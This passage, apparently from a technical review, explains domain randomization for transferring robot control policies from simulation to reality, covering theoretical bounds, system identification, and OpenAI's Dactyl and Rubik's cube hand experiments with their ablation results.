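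When friction and mass vary continuously, there are infinitely many possible simulators. Chen and colleagues get a similar bound for this case if the policy's return changes smoothly across simulators near the real one, a condition much like the one for coverage. They divide the bound by the probability of drawing a simulator in that neighbourhood, so wider ranges weaken the guarantee. Doubling the width of a range halves the share of draws near the true value, and doubling ten ranges at once cuts it by a factor of about a thousand. Without the smoothness condition, the loss can be of order H again. For example, if every simulator has a safe with a different code, knowing all the possible codes does not help much when there are too many to try.

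The results above all require that a policy can get from any state to any other in an expected time of at most D. Without this, a mistake may be irreversible, and a policy may have to gamble. Suppose one door leads to a room that gives a reward at every step, and another leads to an empty room with no exit. The doors are swapped in half of the simulators, and nothing reveals which is which. In at least one of the two versions, any policy will choose the wrong door at least half the time and then receive no reward. The same problem arises when the first push sends a puck out of the arm's reach, because the robot could learn about the friction only from a push that leaves it unable to try again.

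These results explain which conditions matter, but they don't predict Peng's 89%. For finitely many simulators that may be nearly alike, the full bound is of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}$$

With just ten simulators, D = 10 and the unspecified constant set to 1, this bound falls below the trivial limit of H only after about 1.7 million steps. At 25 actions a second, that is more than 18 hours of continuous pushing, while Peng's real attempts lasted 200 steps.

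### How well the assumptions hold

Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the policy with the best average performance across simulators, which no practical algorithm guarantees. If the trained policy falls short of that average by η, their argument still limits its loss in any one simulator to at most M × (C + η). But when M, the number of simulators, is large, even a small η makes this bound useless.

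The assumption of memory is easier to meet, since an engineer can give the policy memory. Chen and colleagues conclude that a policy without memory cannot guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than H, because it cannot identify the simulator. This is a worst-case result, and Peng's memoryless policy still succeeded two times in three on a task that let it try again.

Real robots also have continuous motor commands, while Chen and colleagues assume finite sets of states and actions. Xu and Tran (2026) write in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that every bound they know of requires at least a finite set of actions. An exception for linear systems, described below, does not cover a robot arm in contact with a puck.

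Xu and Tran's own experiment shows how a real machine can violate the assumption of recovery. They trained a controller to swing up a pendulum mounted on a cart, using a simulator with fixed physics and no noise. On the real cart, the controller flipped the motor voltage between its two extremes so fast that within about two seconds the cart slipped and broke a plastic wheel, which no later action could repair. Their final version worked in every experiment, but it combined randomization with a gradual increase in difficulty and a filter that smoothed the motor signal. Xu and Tran call the filter critical for protecting the equipment, so randomization alone doesn't explain the success.

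The strongest assumption is that the real world belongs to the set of simulators. If it doesn't, the bounds don't apply to the real robot, though a policy may still work, as Peng's did with the chips.

A policy can handle physics not covered in training by stopping partway through a task. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, prove guarantees for policies that imitate an expert and can stop in this way. Their algorithm collects several policies that fit the expert's demonstrations under the old physics. It also uses recordings of the states the expert passes through under the new physics, without the expert's actions. The robot continues only while the chosen policies agree on the action. Given enough data, it rarely stops under the old physics, and under the new physics it does nearly as well as the expert until it stops. The guarantees hold for any change in physics, but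 the method needs recordings from the new setting, unlike zero-shot transfer, and stopping is a poor safety measure for a machine such as a drone in flight.

### What recorded data adds

Chen's policy has to discover the physics during the attempt. An engineer can instead collect data to measure the physics beforehand, which roboticists call *system identification*, and randomize only over what remains uncertain. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025) analysed this combination for linear systems in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*. In these systems, the state and control input are continuous, and the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input plus random noise.

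They compare three ways to design a controller from N recorded experiments. *Certainty equivalence* treats the best estimate of the physics as if it were true. *Robust control* defines a region around the estimate that very probably contains the truth, and optimizes for the worst case in it. Domain randomization samples from the same region and optimizes average performance. The region's width shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

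A simple example from their paper shows the danger of trusting the estimate. Without control, a system multiplies its state by 1.05 at every step, so the state slowly grows without bound. The engineer's estimate of this factor is 1.01. Because the cost function penalizes control effort heavily, the controller based on the estimate subtracts only 0.0424 times the state. The true system then still grows by a factor of 1.0076 per step, and its cost is infinite. Randomizing the factor between, say, 0.95 and 1.07 would rule this controller out, because it fails in part of that range, and an infinite cost in any appreciable share of worlds makes the average infinite. The average therefore can't hide the failure, as it could hide a disaster in a rare world in the earlier examples.

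Fujinami and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the extra cost of the randomized controller falls in proportion to 1/N, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. Certainty equivalence also achieves this. Their bound for robust control falls as 1/N but is larger, and they suspect the difference is real. With little data, the randomized controller stabilized a simulated three-variable system after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needed. They have not been able to prove this advantage, although it is the main practical reason to randomize.

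Their controllers have no memory and multiply the current state by fixed numbers. They can do well without memory because the recorded experiments narrow down the physics before the controller starts. This is consistent with Chen's result, in which the robot has to identify the physics entirely while acting.

Fickinger and colleagues study how to fit the distribution itself to recorded data. Suppose the real robot was in state s, took action a and ended up in s′. Each setting ξ of the simulator gives that outcome some probability. The method chooses a bell-shaped distribution over ξ, with centre m and spread Σ, that makes all the recorded outcomes as probable as possible:

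$$\max_{m,\,\Sigma} \; \sum_i \log \, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(m,\Sigma)}\big[\,P_\xi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)\,\big]$$

As the data grows, m provably approaches the true parameters and the spread shrinks to zero. With unlimited data, the method therefore stops randomizing and becomes ordinary system identification. The proof requires that the recordings contain enough information. Recordings of an arm that never touches the puck can't reveal the puck's friction, however many there are. In such cases the fit approaches a set of distributions that explain the data equally well, and some of those may have the wrong friction. These convergence results apply to the fitted distribution and do not by themselves bound how much performance a policy trained on it will lose.

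### Choosing the ranges

Peng and colleagues set several of their ranges as round multiples of the default values, a common way to choose ranges by hand. Other methods use real data. SimOpt alternates between running trials on the real robot and updating the distribution. BayRn searches for the distribution whose policies score best in a few real trials. DROPO fits the distribution to existing recordings, much as in Fickinger's analysis, and DROID adjusts the simulator to match a single human demonstration.

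Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, tested whether a wide randomization range can make up for a lack of measurement. Their "real" system was a second simulated pendulum with a hidden mass and length, both well above the engineer's initial guess. They varied both the number of test runs used to estimate these values and the width of the range around the estimates, with ten training runs per combination. Scores are negative, and those closer to zero are better.

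Without randomization, the policy scored −771 with no measurement, −344 after ten test runs, and −337 after fifty. With no measurement, randomizing over a very wide range that included the true values gave −749, no real improvement. Once there was any data, widening the range never helped, and the widest range lowered the score by 165 to 198 points. The estimates helped even though, after fifty runs, they were still more than half as far from the true values as the initial guess.

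These results are much less favorable to randomization than Peng's, but there are important differences between the two experiments. Rizvi and Tomar do not report giving their policy any memory, so it could probably learn only the kind of compromise described above. Their pendulum also had only two unknowns, and the simulator could reproduce it exactly. They expect randomization to be more useful when the simulator leaves something out, and they found that randomizing over a wide range helped when the initial guess was very far off and no measurements were available.

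The way the program samples within a range also affects the policy. Mehta and colleagues found in 2020 that uniform sampling can produce poor policies with highly variable performance. Their method, Active Domain Randomization, trains more often on the settings where the policy behaves most differently from how it behaves in a reference simulator. It is distinct from the automatic domain randomization used for the Rubik's cube hand. Active Domain Randomization can make better use of a given range, but someone still has to choose that range.

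A simpler option is to leave the parameters alone and push the simulated objects with random forces. Rizvi and Tomar cite a 2020 study by Valassakis and colleagues in which this was competitive with policies that adapt as they act, under conditions where the simulator could not fully match reality. One plausible reason is that an extra force on a simulated object can account for any difference between its acceleration and the real object's, whether the cause is friction, a dragging cable or a bag of chips. The engineer has to choose how strong the forces should be, but doesn't need a list of possible simulator errors. However, forces that change at random give a policy nothing stable to identify, so this training rewards constant correction. A real table that is always slippery produces the same error on every push, and a policy with memory could learn to anticipate it.

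## Turning a block in a robot hand

A robot arm can often push a puck back after pushing it too far, but a robot hand can't pick up a block it has dropped. Chen's bounds don't cover tasks like this, in which a single mistake can be irreversible. The research laboratory OpenAI built Dactyl, a system that learned entirely in simulation to turn a block in a five-fingered robot hand. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) removed the randomizations group by group, tested the resulting policies on the real hand and listed the result of every trial.

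### The hand and its two networks

The Shadow Dexterous Hand has 24 joints, moved by 20 electric motors that pull on tendons. It had been on sale since 2005, but few people used it because it is hard to control. At the start of a trial, a researcher placed a block on the palm and a program drew a random target orientation. A rotation succeeded if the block came within 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) of the target, and the program then drew a new target. The trial ended when the block fell, when the hand spent more than 80 seconds on one target, or after 50 successes in a row. In training, the time limit for each target was only 8 seconds.

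Dactyl uses two networks, which OpenAI trained separately. A vision network estimates the block's position and orientation from three camera images. A control network receives this estimate, the positions of the five fingertips and the rotation still needed. About 12 times a second, it outputs how far to turn the joints. Like Peng's policy, it has an LSTM for memory. Another network, which received the exact simulated state, helped to train it. The researchers could test the control network on its own by tracking the block with motion-capture markers instead of the vision network.

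The vision network trained on rendered images of a million simulated states. The program gave the robot any colour but changed the hue of the block's faces by only 1%. Tobin's detector could ignore colour, but this network needs the markings on the faces to determine the block's orientation, because a cube with identical faces looks the same in 24 orientations.

On real images, the vision network's average error was 5.0 degrees and 9.3 mm, compared with 2.7 degrees and 3.1 mm on simulated images of the kind it had trained on. OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018) reports that real training images helped at first, but training on simulated images alone eventually did just as well.

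### The reward

At each step, the control network's reward was the reduction in the angle between the block's orientation and the target:

$$r_t = d_t - d_{t+1}$$

Here d is the remaining angle in radians. The program added 5 for reaching a target and subtracted 20 for dropping the block.

The rewards for turning the block toward one target add up to the starting angle minus the final one, because the intermediate angles cancel. Rocking the block back and forth therefore earns practically nothing. Two orientations can differ by at most π radians, so turning the block earns at most about 3.1 per target, less than the bonus for reaching the target. A drop cancels the bonuses from four successes and ends the attempt, so training strongly favoured keeping hold of the block. The targets were random, so repeating one fixed movement would have earned little. This is also relevant to which goal the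 policy learned to pursue.

### What varied in the simulator

The program drew these quantities at the start of each attempt and then held them fixed:

| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Block dimensions | 0.95 to 1.05 times the default |
| Mass of the block and of each part of the hand | 0.5 to 1.5 times the default |
| Surface friction | 0.7 to 1.3 times the default |
| Joint damping | 0.3 to 3 times the default |
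| Motor gain | 0.75 to 1.5 times the default |
| Limits of joint movement | shifted, typically by 0.15 radians |
| Gravity, in each direction | shifted, typically by 0.4 m/s² |

A sideways shift of 0.4 m/s² in gravity has much the same effect as tilting the hand by about 2 degrees, so this also prepared the policy for a hand mounted at a slightly different angle.

Most of these ranges are much narrower than Peng's; friction, for example, varied less than twofold. Andrychowicz and colleagues could use narrower ranges because they had calibrated the simulator first. They moved each finger of the real hand through its full range and then back and forth, recorded the movements, and adjusted 264 simulator settings until the simulated fingers moved the same way. They found it important to centre the ranges on realistic values. Dactyl therefore combines randomization with system identification,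 and its results don't show how well randomization would have worked without calibration.

The program also added noise to the control network's observations. Part of the noise stayed constant throughout an attempt, like the error from a misplaced marker, and part changed at every reading.

Last, Andrychowicz and colleagues added rough versions of effects that the basic simulator lacked. One was the slack in the tendons, which delays a joint's response when its motor reverses. In each attempt, the commands to about half of the motors arrived 80 milliseconds late. Fingertip markers sometimes disappeared for a second, and small random forces pushed on the block. They call this group "unmodeled effects", although the expanded simulator does model most of them crudely. The exception is the random forces, which stand in for whatever the simulator still lacks.

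### Leaving out the touch sensors

The hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, but the researchers did not connect them to the policy. Each sensor measures the pressure of fluid in a small balloon inside the fingertip. The pressure rises with the force of contact, but it also depends on the temperature, the air pressure in the room and the shape of the contact. These readings are hard to reproduce in a simulator, even though it can easily determine whether a finger is touching the block.

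The researchers also withheld the joint-angle sensors from the policy because their readings are noisy and hard to calibrate, so only the low-level motor controller used them. OpenAI reports that the hand generally did better with a few sensors that the simulator could model well than with many that it couldn't. Point Bridge similarly avoided problems with colour by keeping it out of the policy's input.

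More recent projects have used touch but kept only the part of the signal that is easy to simulate. *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) reduces each touch reading to contact or no contact, because graded values depend on how the sensor is mounted and on the simulator's contact settings. In *No Eyes, No Problem* (2026), Deshmukh, Agarwal and colleagues used joint readings and on/off touch signals to rotate two balls in a related Shadow hand, without cameras or further training on the real robot. The review *Tactile-Based Robotic Manipulation* (2026) describes a growing number of projects that instead simulate richer signals, such as contact forces or the raw images that some touch sensors produce.

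### The cost of variation

Without randomization, a policy learned to turn the block in simulation after about 3 years of experience, which took an hour and a half to compute. With everything randomized, a policy needed about 100 years of experience to reach the same performance, which took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and 8 graphics processors. Andrychowicz and colleagues attribute most of the training time to making the policy robust to different physics.

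Nakashima (2018), in *A robotic hand can juggle a cube*, put the computing bill at $3,500. That was probably a small part of the project's cost, because a team of researchers had worked on the hand for about a year.

### Which randomizations mattered

The researchers trained five control policies, leaving out different groups of randomizations, and gave each one ten trials on the real hand. They used motion capture to track the block. They interleaved the trials so that gradual wear on the hand would affect all five policies about equally. The table shows the number of consecutive successes.

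| Training | Median | Individual trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomized | 13 | 50, 41, 29, 27, 14, 12, 6, 4, 4, 1 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 | 45, 35, 23, 11, 9, 8, 7, 6, 6, 1 |
| No physics randomization | 2 | 7, 7, 7, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |
| No added effects | 2 | 16, 7, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Nothing randomized | 0 | 6, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The results for the fully randomized policy range from 1 to 50, a spread that could arise even if conditions stayed the same between trials. The policy completed 188 rotations and failed 9 times, or about once in 22 attempted rotations. If the chance of failure were the same at every rotation, about one trial in ten would reach 50 and about one in six would end after three successes or fewer. The policy trained without physics randomization and the one trained without the added effects each failed about once in every four or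 five attempted rotations. The policy trained with no randomization failed about half the time.

The hand typically completed 13 rotations before a failure, and about 95% of individual rotations succeeded. MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself to rotate* (2018) reported this as 13 successes in 50 tries, which makes the hand sound much worse than it was. A 95% success rate is still far from industrial reliability. Rodney Brooks, whose 1992 warning about simulated robots appears above, told the magazine that the hand would not fit into an industrial workflow any time soon.

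Both the physics randomization and the added effects were evidently necessary, since removing either one did almost as much harm as removing everything. However, the researchers measured the slack in the real tendons and varied it around those values, so part of the benefit of the added effects may have come from a more accurate simulator rather than from randomization. They also removed all the added effects at once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tendon slack from that of delays or random forces. Each row of the table describes a single trained policy, so the ten trials show how variable that policy is, but not how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training.

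The effect of observation noise depended on how the researchers tracked the block. With motion capture, which is very accurate, the medians with and without noise (13 and 8.5) were too close to tell apart with only ten trials. With the vision network, leaving out the noise lowered the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

The vision network's typical position error was larger than the noise in training, but the fully randomized policy did almost as well with the network as with motion capture. The policy could evidently tolerate somewhat larger errors than it had trained on. The researchers still found it helpful to use a white background and wipe the block between trials.

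### Evidence that the policy adapts

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested whether memory helps, as Peng's group had done with the puck, by training two policies without it. On the real hand, these had medians of 3.5 and 3, compared with 13 for the LSTM policy.

This comparison is weaker than the one between randomizations, because the researchers tested the three policies at different times. The hand often broke, and repairs changed how it behaved. When OpenAI later retested the same LSTM policy, its median fell from 13 to 2. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) says changes in the robot and the simulator presumably caused the drop. Differences between testing dates could therefore be as large as the apparent benefit of memory.

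The evidence from simulation is better. The LSTM policy achieved about twice as many rotations as a policy without memory when everything was randomized, but the two learned equally fast and reached the same level when nothing was. Memory was therefore useful because the simulations varied. But they varied in noise, delays and missing markers as well as physics, so a policy could use memory to smooth out noisy readings, or to keep track of a fingertip whose marker had disappeared, without learning anything about the block.

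After 5 seconds of simulated handling, the researchers could tell from the LSTM's internal state whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The block's dimensions varied by at most 5% either way, and the training objective did not include estimating them. The internal state therefore contained information about size, but this result does not show that the policy used it to choose its movements. One test would be to replace the internal state with one from an attempt with a larger block and check whether the fingers then moved differently, but the researchers do not report doing this.

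Memory may also help a policy get unstuck. On the real hand, the policies without memory often got stuck until time ran out. If a push doesn't move the block, the next observation is almost the same as the last, so a policy without memory tends to repeat the push. A policy with memory can try something else, even if it has no estimate of the friction or the block's size.

*Learning Dexterity* (Paino, Petron and colleagues, 2019) describes the combination of varied environments and memory as *meta-learning*, roughly learning how to learn. The simulated results fit that description, but on the real hand nobody separated adaptation to the physics from these other uses of memory.

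### Why the real hand did worse

In simulation, the median was 50 rotations, the most a trial allowed. The average was 43.4, which corresponds to roughly one failure in 175 rotations if every rotation is equally likely to fail. By that estimate, the policy failed about eight times as often on the real hand as in simulation.

The simulator could not reproduce some of the physical causes at any setting. MuJoCo, the physics simulator OpenAI used, treated every part of the hand as rigid, while the real hand has soft rubber fingertips and tendons that stretch. The simulator does model other causes, such as friction and damping, but these are hard to measure and change as the robot wears. Wider ranges might have covered them. The study does not measure how much each kind of error contributed to the drop from 50 to 13.

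A timing bug in the software also affected performance. OpenAI describes an engineer who kept getting better results than colleagues with the same policy because the engineer's faster laptop hid the bug. Everyone else's results improved once the team fixed it. The policy had trained with random delays, but evidently that training did not fully prepare it for the delay this bug caused.

**Wrist movement.** The hand most often dropped the block while tilting its wrist down, so the researchers locked that joint and continued training the policy. The average in simulation barely changed, rising from 43.4 to 44.2 successes, but the median on the real hand rose from 13 to 28.5. The researchers ran these trials at different times too, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Still, tilting the wrist appears to have been much riskier on the real hand than in simulation.

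Andrychowicz and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they mention that the joint often broke, probably because it carried the greatest load. The range for its motor strength might have been too narrow, or a tendon might have stretched under the load, which the simulator could not reproduce. Locking the joint avoided the problem but did not show which explanation was right.

The hand sometimes dropped the block soon after a trial began. The researchers conjecture that the policy may have misidentified some aspect of its environment. The fully randomized policy had six successes or fewer in four trials out of ten, and a constant failure rate would produce about three such trials. The counts therefore give little reason to think that drops were especially likely at the start of a trial. If misidentification did cause the early drops, the real physics could still have been well within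 the training ranges, because the policy needs time to identify any physics.

Sometimes an edge of the block caught in a screw hole in the hand. Here the cause is clear, because the simulated hand had no screw holes. No friction setting could reproduce their effect, just as none could reproduce the strip of tape in the sliding-block example. The random forces were also a poor substitute, because they were typically about a tenth of the block's weight in each direction and did not depend on where the block was. The researchers could have added the holes to the simulated hand, but only if they had known that the holes mattered.

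Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI also continued training the block policy on an octagonal prism, with the same randomizations. On the real hand, the median was 5 successes, compared with 30 in simulation. They were surprised that ranges designed for the block worked for the prism at all. The block scored higher on the real hand, but the prism was also harder to turn in simulation, so the difference doesn't show that the ranges suited the prism badly. They think more tuning and additional randomization could improve the result.

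With a sphere, the hand never managed more than a few rotations in a row. The researchers suggest this may be because they had not varied any of the simulator's settings for rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to imperfections that the simulator leaves out, such as the hand's screw holes.

The first explanation involves a setting that the researchers could have varied. MuJoCo has a coefficient of rolling friction, which can stop a simulated ball from rolling indefinitely across a flat surface, according to its manual. Real rolling friction comes from small deformations where two objects touch, so this setting can reproduce one effect of a soft fingertip even though the simulated fingertip is rigid. The second explanation involves missing geometry, which no friction setting can add. The researchers report no experiment that separates the two explanations. Deshmukh and colleagues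 have since shown that a similar hand can handle balls, but their hand made two balls circle each other rather than turning one ball to a chosen orientation, so their success doesn't show why Dactyl failed.

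## Solving a Rubik's cube with automatically widened randomization

OpenAI's researchers spent months tuning Dactyl's ranges by hand, but the tuned ranges no longer worked well after the equipment changed. The researchers later put more rubber on the fingertips, upgraded the tendons and reset the motors' torque limits, and after these changes the 2018 policy's median fell from 13 rotations to 2, as described above. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, they replaced the hand-set ranges with *automatic domain randomization* (ADR), which widens a parameter's range whenever the policy performs well at the edge of that range. They tested ADR on the same block and then on a Rubik's cube, which the hand had to hold and turn at the same time.

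Kociemba's solver, a standard program, worked out how to solve the puzzle and passed the moves to the neural network one step at a time. Each step was either a *rotation*, in which the fingers turn the top face by 90 degrees, or a *flip*, in which they turn the whole cube so that a different face is on top. Flips let the hand always turn the top face, which was far easier to turn than the others. The reward was the same as for the block.

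### How ADR widens a range

ADR starts from a single simulation, with every parameter at a value calibrated against the real hand. It then repeats this procedure:

1. Choose one parameter at random and fix it at the lower or upper edge of its range. Draw all the others from their own ranges.
2. Run the policy for one attempt and count its successes, up to a maximum of 50.
3. After 240 attempts at the same edge, average the counts. If the average is at least 20, move the edge outward by one small step. If it is 10 or less, move the edge back by one step. Otherwise leave it alone.

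About half of all attempts are tests like these. In the rest, the program draws every parameter from its current range. The policy learns from both kinds.

The cube's size shows how gradual the process is. The program sets it with an adjustable number λ:

$$\text{size} = 5.7\text{ cm} \times e^{0.15\lambda}$$

Each step moves one edge of λ's range by 0.02, which changes the smallest or largest cube size by 0.3%. By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Reaching those sizes took about 50 steps in each direction, so each edge required at least 12,000 test attempts.

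Widening the ranges gradually makes training faster. In simulation, OpenAI compared a policy trained with ADR to policies trained from the start on fixed ranges as wide as those ADR had reached. The ADR policy improved much sooner, and the wider the fixed ranges were, the longer training took. OpenAI suspects that a policy would never learn if the fixed ranges were wide enough, because it would almost never succeed and so would get no useful reward.

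People still have to choose which parameters ADR varies, how λ translates into physical units and what counts as a pass. The pass mark is 20 successes out of 50, so a range can widen while the policy still fails many attempts at its edge. The tests also take place entirely in simulation, so a range widens when the policy can cope with more variation, whether or not the real world varies that much. By the end of training, simulated gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², although its real value is well known. This extra variation may still help by standing in for other errors in the simulated forces on the cube, but ADR cannot check that.

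### Disturbances from random networks

ADR can widen only the ranges it has, so it can't directly vary an effect that the simulator lacks. The researchers tried to cover such effects with a second neural network that interferes with the hand. Its weights are random, and the program redraws them for every attempt. At each step, the simulated motors receive a blend of the two networks' commands:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{random}}$$

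Automatic domain randomization (ADR) gradually widens the range of α, which sets how strongly the random network interferes. The network can also push and twist the pieces of the cube.

The random network improves on Dactyl's random forces, which did not depend on where the block was. It receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube, so its interference can be strong in one position and absent in another, as with a joint that sticks at a certain angle. The network stays the same throughout an attempt, so a policy with memory can learn about it. In simulated tests, random networks worked better than networks trained to make the policy fail. OpenAI attributes this to their greater variety, but does not report how much they helped on the real hand.

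### Measuring the width of the ranges

The researchers summarise how far ADR has widened the ranges in one number, the *ADR entropy*. This is the average natural logarithm of the widths of the ranges. For d parameters with widths w₁ to w_d, it is

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log w_i$$

Suppose a simulator varies only friction and mass, in the same kind of adjustable units as λ:

| Width for friction | Width for mass | ADR entropy |
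|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 |

Doubling the widths of both the friction and mass ranges raises the entropy by 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Quadrupling the width of the friction range and leaving the mass range unchanged raises it by the same amount. Entropy therefore measures the overall amount of variation, but two policies with the same entropy may have trained on very different simulations. It also doesn't measure whether the ranges include the real robot's friction and mass.

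### Results with the block

OpenAI tested each block policy in ten trials on the real hand, again with a maximum of 50 successes per trial. The simulated scores are averages over 500 trials, with ranges similar to those used in 2018. The last column is the total number of attempted rotations divided by the number of failures.

| Policy | Training time | ADR entropy | Mean in simulation | Median on real hand | Real attempts per failure |
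|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, original test | – | – | 43.4 | 13 | 22 |
| 2018 policy, altered hand | – | – | 33.8 | 2 | 5 |
| Hand-set ranges, retrained | 13.8 days | −0.35 | 42.5 | 1 | 4 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 2 | 4 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 11.5 | 14 |
| ADR, XL | longer | 0.31 | 45.0 | 12.5 | 17 |
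| ADR, XXL | longer | 0.39 | 46.7 | 42 | 54 |

For the policy with hand-set ranges, OpenAI measured ADR entropy after training by letting ADR widen the ranges as far as the finished policy could cope with them. The result, −0.35, is therefore an upper bound on the entropy the policy trained at. The XXL ranges were on average about twice as wide as the ranges at that bound. Widening every parameter at once has a large combined effect. If there were 20 parameters, doubling every width would multiply the number of distinguishable combinations by about a million.

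The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on hand-set ranges and the one from the large ADR run, because both had the same network design, computing power and training time. The hand-set policy scored slightly higher in simulation, where it faced the kind of variation it had trained on, but its median score on the real hand was 1, compared with 11.5 for the ADR policy.

However, OpenAI had not retuned the manually set ranges after altering the robot hand. The comparison therefore shows that ADR can spare engineers from retuning, not that it beats ranges tuned for the robot. The 2018 ranges gave a median of 13 on the hand they had been tuned for, about as good as the large ADR run. Unlike the manual randomization, ADR also varied the strength of the random network, so some of the benefit may have come from this new kind of variation rather than from wider ranges.

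Wider randomization probably does not explain all of the rise in the median to 42. The XXL ranges were only about 9% wider than the XL ranges on average, but the median more than tripled. OpenAI trained its best policies for months on more computers, and changed the network, the simulation and the training settings during that time. The longer training and these changes may have contributed, and so may chance, because each policy had only ten trials.

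Even within a single run, the effects of training time and randomization width are hard to separate. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of one policy at different stages of training, so the one with the widest ranges had also trained longest. Comparing policies trained for the same amount of time on different fixed ranges would help to separate the two effects, but OpenAI made that comparison only in simulation, not on the real hand.

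### The effect of a better simulator

OpenAI had also improved the simulated hand. In each finger except the thumb, one tendon moves the last two joints. On the real hand, the joint nearer the palm bends first, but the old simulator bent both by about the same amount. The researchers added simulated tendons and pulleys that reproduced the real order, and they recalibrated the joints.

On a simplified Rubik's cube with only two turning faces, a policy trained in the old simulator averaged 4.8 rotations on the real hand, and one trained in the new simulator averaged 14.3. The test doesn't separate the effect of the new simulated tendons from that of the recalibration. The simulator improvements can't explain the gap between the ADR policy and the retrained policy with manually set randomization, because both trained in the improved simulator, but they might explain part of the gap between those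 policies and the ones from 2018.

Calibrating the simulator to make it more accurate roughly tripled the hand's performance, and ADR itself started from calibrated values. At least for the hand, the calibration result contradicts the claim in OpenAI's announcement, also called *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, that ADR "frees us from having an accurate model of the real world."

The claim is closer to the truth for the cube, which OpenAI calibrated only very roughly. The simulated cube consisted of 26 rigid pieces held together by joints and contact forces. In early versions, the pieces had sharp edges, so a slightly misaligned face stopped the neighbouring faces from turning. Real cubes tolerate more misalignment, and the researchers fixed the simulated one by bevelling its pieces' edges by 1.4 mm. So people still had to find out which properties of a cube matter and build them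 into the simulator before ADR could vary anything.

### Seeing the cube

To turn a face, the policy needs the cube's position and orientation and the angle of each of its six faces. As with the block, a vision network estimated the position and orientation. The face angles are harder to estimate because the centre sticker of a face looks the same after every quarter turn. OpenAI therefore cut a corner off each centre sticker so that a single image could show how far the face had turned. Most experiments instead used a Giiker cube, a commercial cube that reports its face angles by Bluetooth. The original measured these angles only in quarter turns, so OpenAI replaced some of its parts to measure them to within about 5 degrees.

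The vision network provides some of the clearest evidence in the project that randomization helps. The table shows average errors in the estimated orientation, position and angle of the top face.

| Visual randomization | Orientation, simulated | Orientation, real | Position, real | Top face, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.95° | 128.83° | 69.4 mm | 85.3° |
| Hand-set ranges | 6.52° | 7.81° | 6.5 mm | 15.9° |
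| ADR, widest | 15.76° | 7.48° | 6.2 mm | 13.8° |

Two orientations chosen at random differ by about 126 degrees on average, and a random guess at the angle of a face is off by 90 degrees on average. On real images, the network trained without randomization therefore did no better than guessing for orientation, and hardly better for the top face. Its position error was larger than the cube. Yet it had the lowest orientation error in simulation. The simulated images all had the same lighting and materials, and the network had evidently come to depend on details missing from the real images.

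Randomizing the images helped much more than setting the randomization ranges automatically. Compared with manually set ranges, ADR reduced the real-world orientation error by only a third of a degree. The error in simulation rose because ADR kept making the images harder. OpenAI had apparently already found good enough visual ranges manually, but its old ranges for control failed badly on the altered robot hand.

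### Results with the Rubik's cube

OpenAI started each trial with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it. Scrambling a cube takes the same movements as solving it in reverse, and starting with a solved cube meant the researchers did not have to scramble one correctly by hand before every trial. They generated one random scramble with the World Cube Association's software and used it in all ten trials for each policy. The scramble took 26 rotations and 17 flips, each counted as a success, for a total of 43. Reaching 22 successes counted as half a scramble. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube or spent more than 128 seconds on one step. If the hand finished the scramble, it started undoing it and continued until it reached 50 successes.

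| Policy | Source of face angles | Median successes | Half scramble | Full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 2 weeks | Giiker cube | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Giiker cube | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, XL | Giiker cube | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, XXL | Giiker cube | 22 | 60% | 20% |
| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

With equal training, ADR barely helped on this task. After two weeks, the ADR policy reached a median of 3 successes and a maximum of 8. Only policies trained for months completed a scramble. Over the whole project, OpenAI used about 13,000 years of simulated experience with the cube, compared with about 100 years for Dactyl's block.

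The percentages are rough because each comes from ten trials. The best policy's results were 50, 50, 42, 24, 22, 22, 21, 19, 13 and 5. One trial ended one step short of a full scramble, and two of the six that reached the halfway mark stopped there. With ten trials, a measured success rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%.

The results also show how errors accumulate over a long task. The best policy failed about once in 35 steps. If every step were equally risky, it would have a 28% chance of completing 43 steps in a row, close to the 20% observed. To succeed in nine trials out of ten, the hand would have to fail no more than about once in 400 steps. At its average speed, it took about seven minutes to get through a full scramble.

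The scramble was a hard test of dexterity because it involved 26 quarter turns, although the position itself was ordinary. OpenAI's announcement calls it "maximally difficult" because no position of the cube needs more turns than that. Only about three of the cube's 43 quintillion positions need so many, however, and a random scramble almost certainly has a shorter solution, which the trials did not use.

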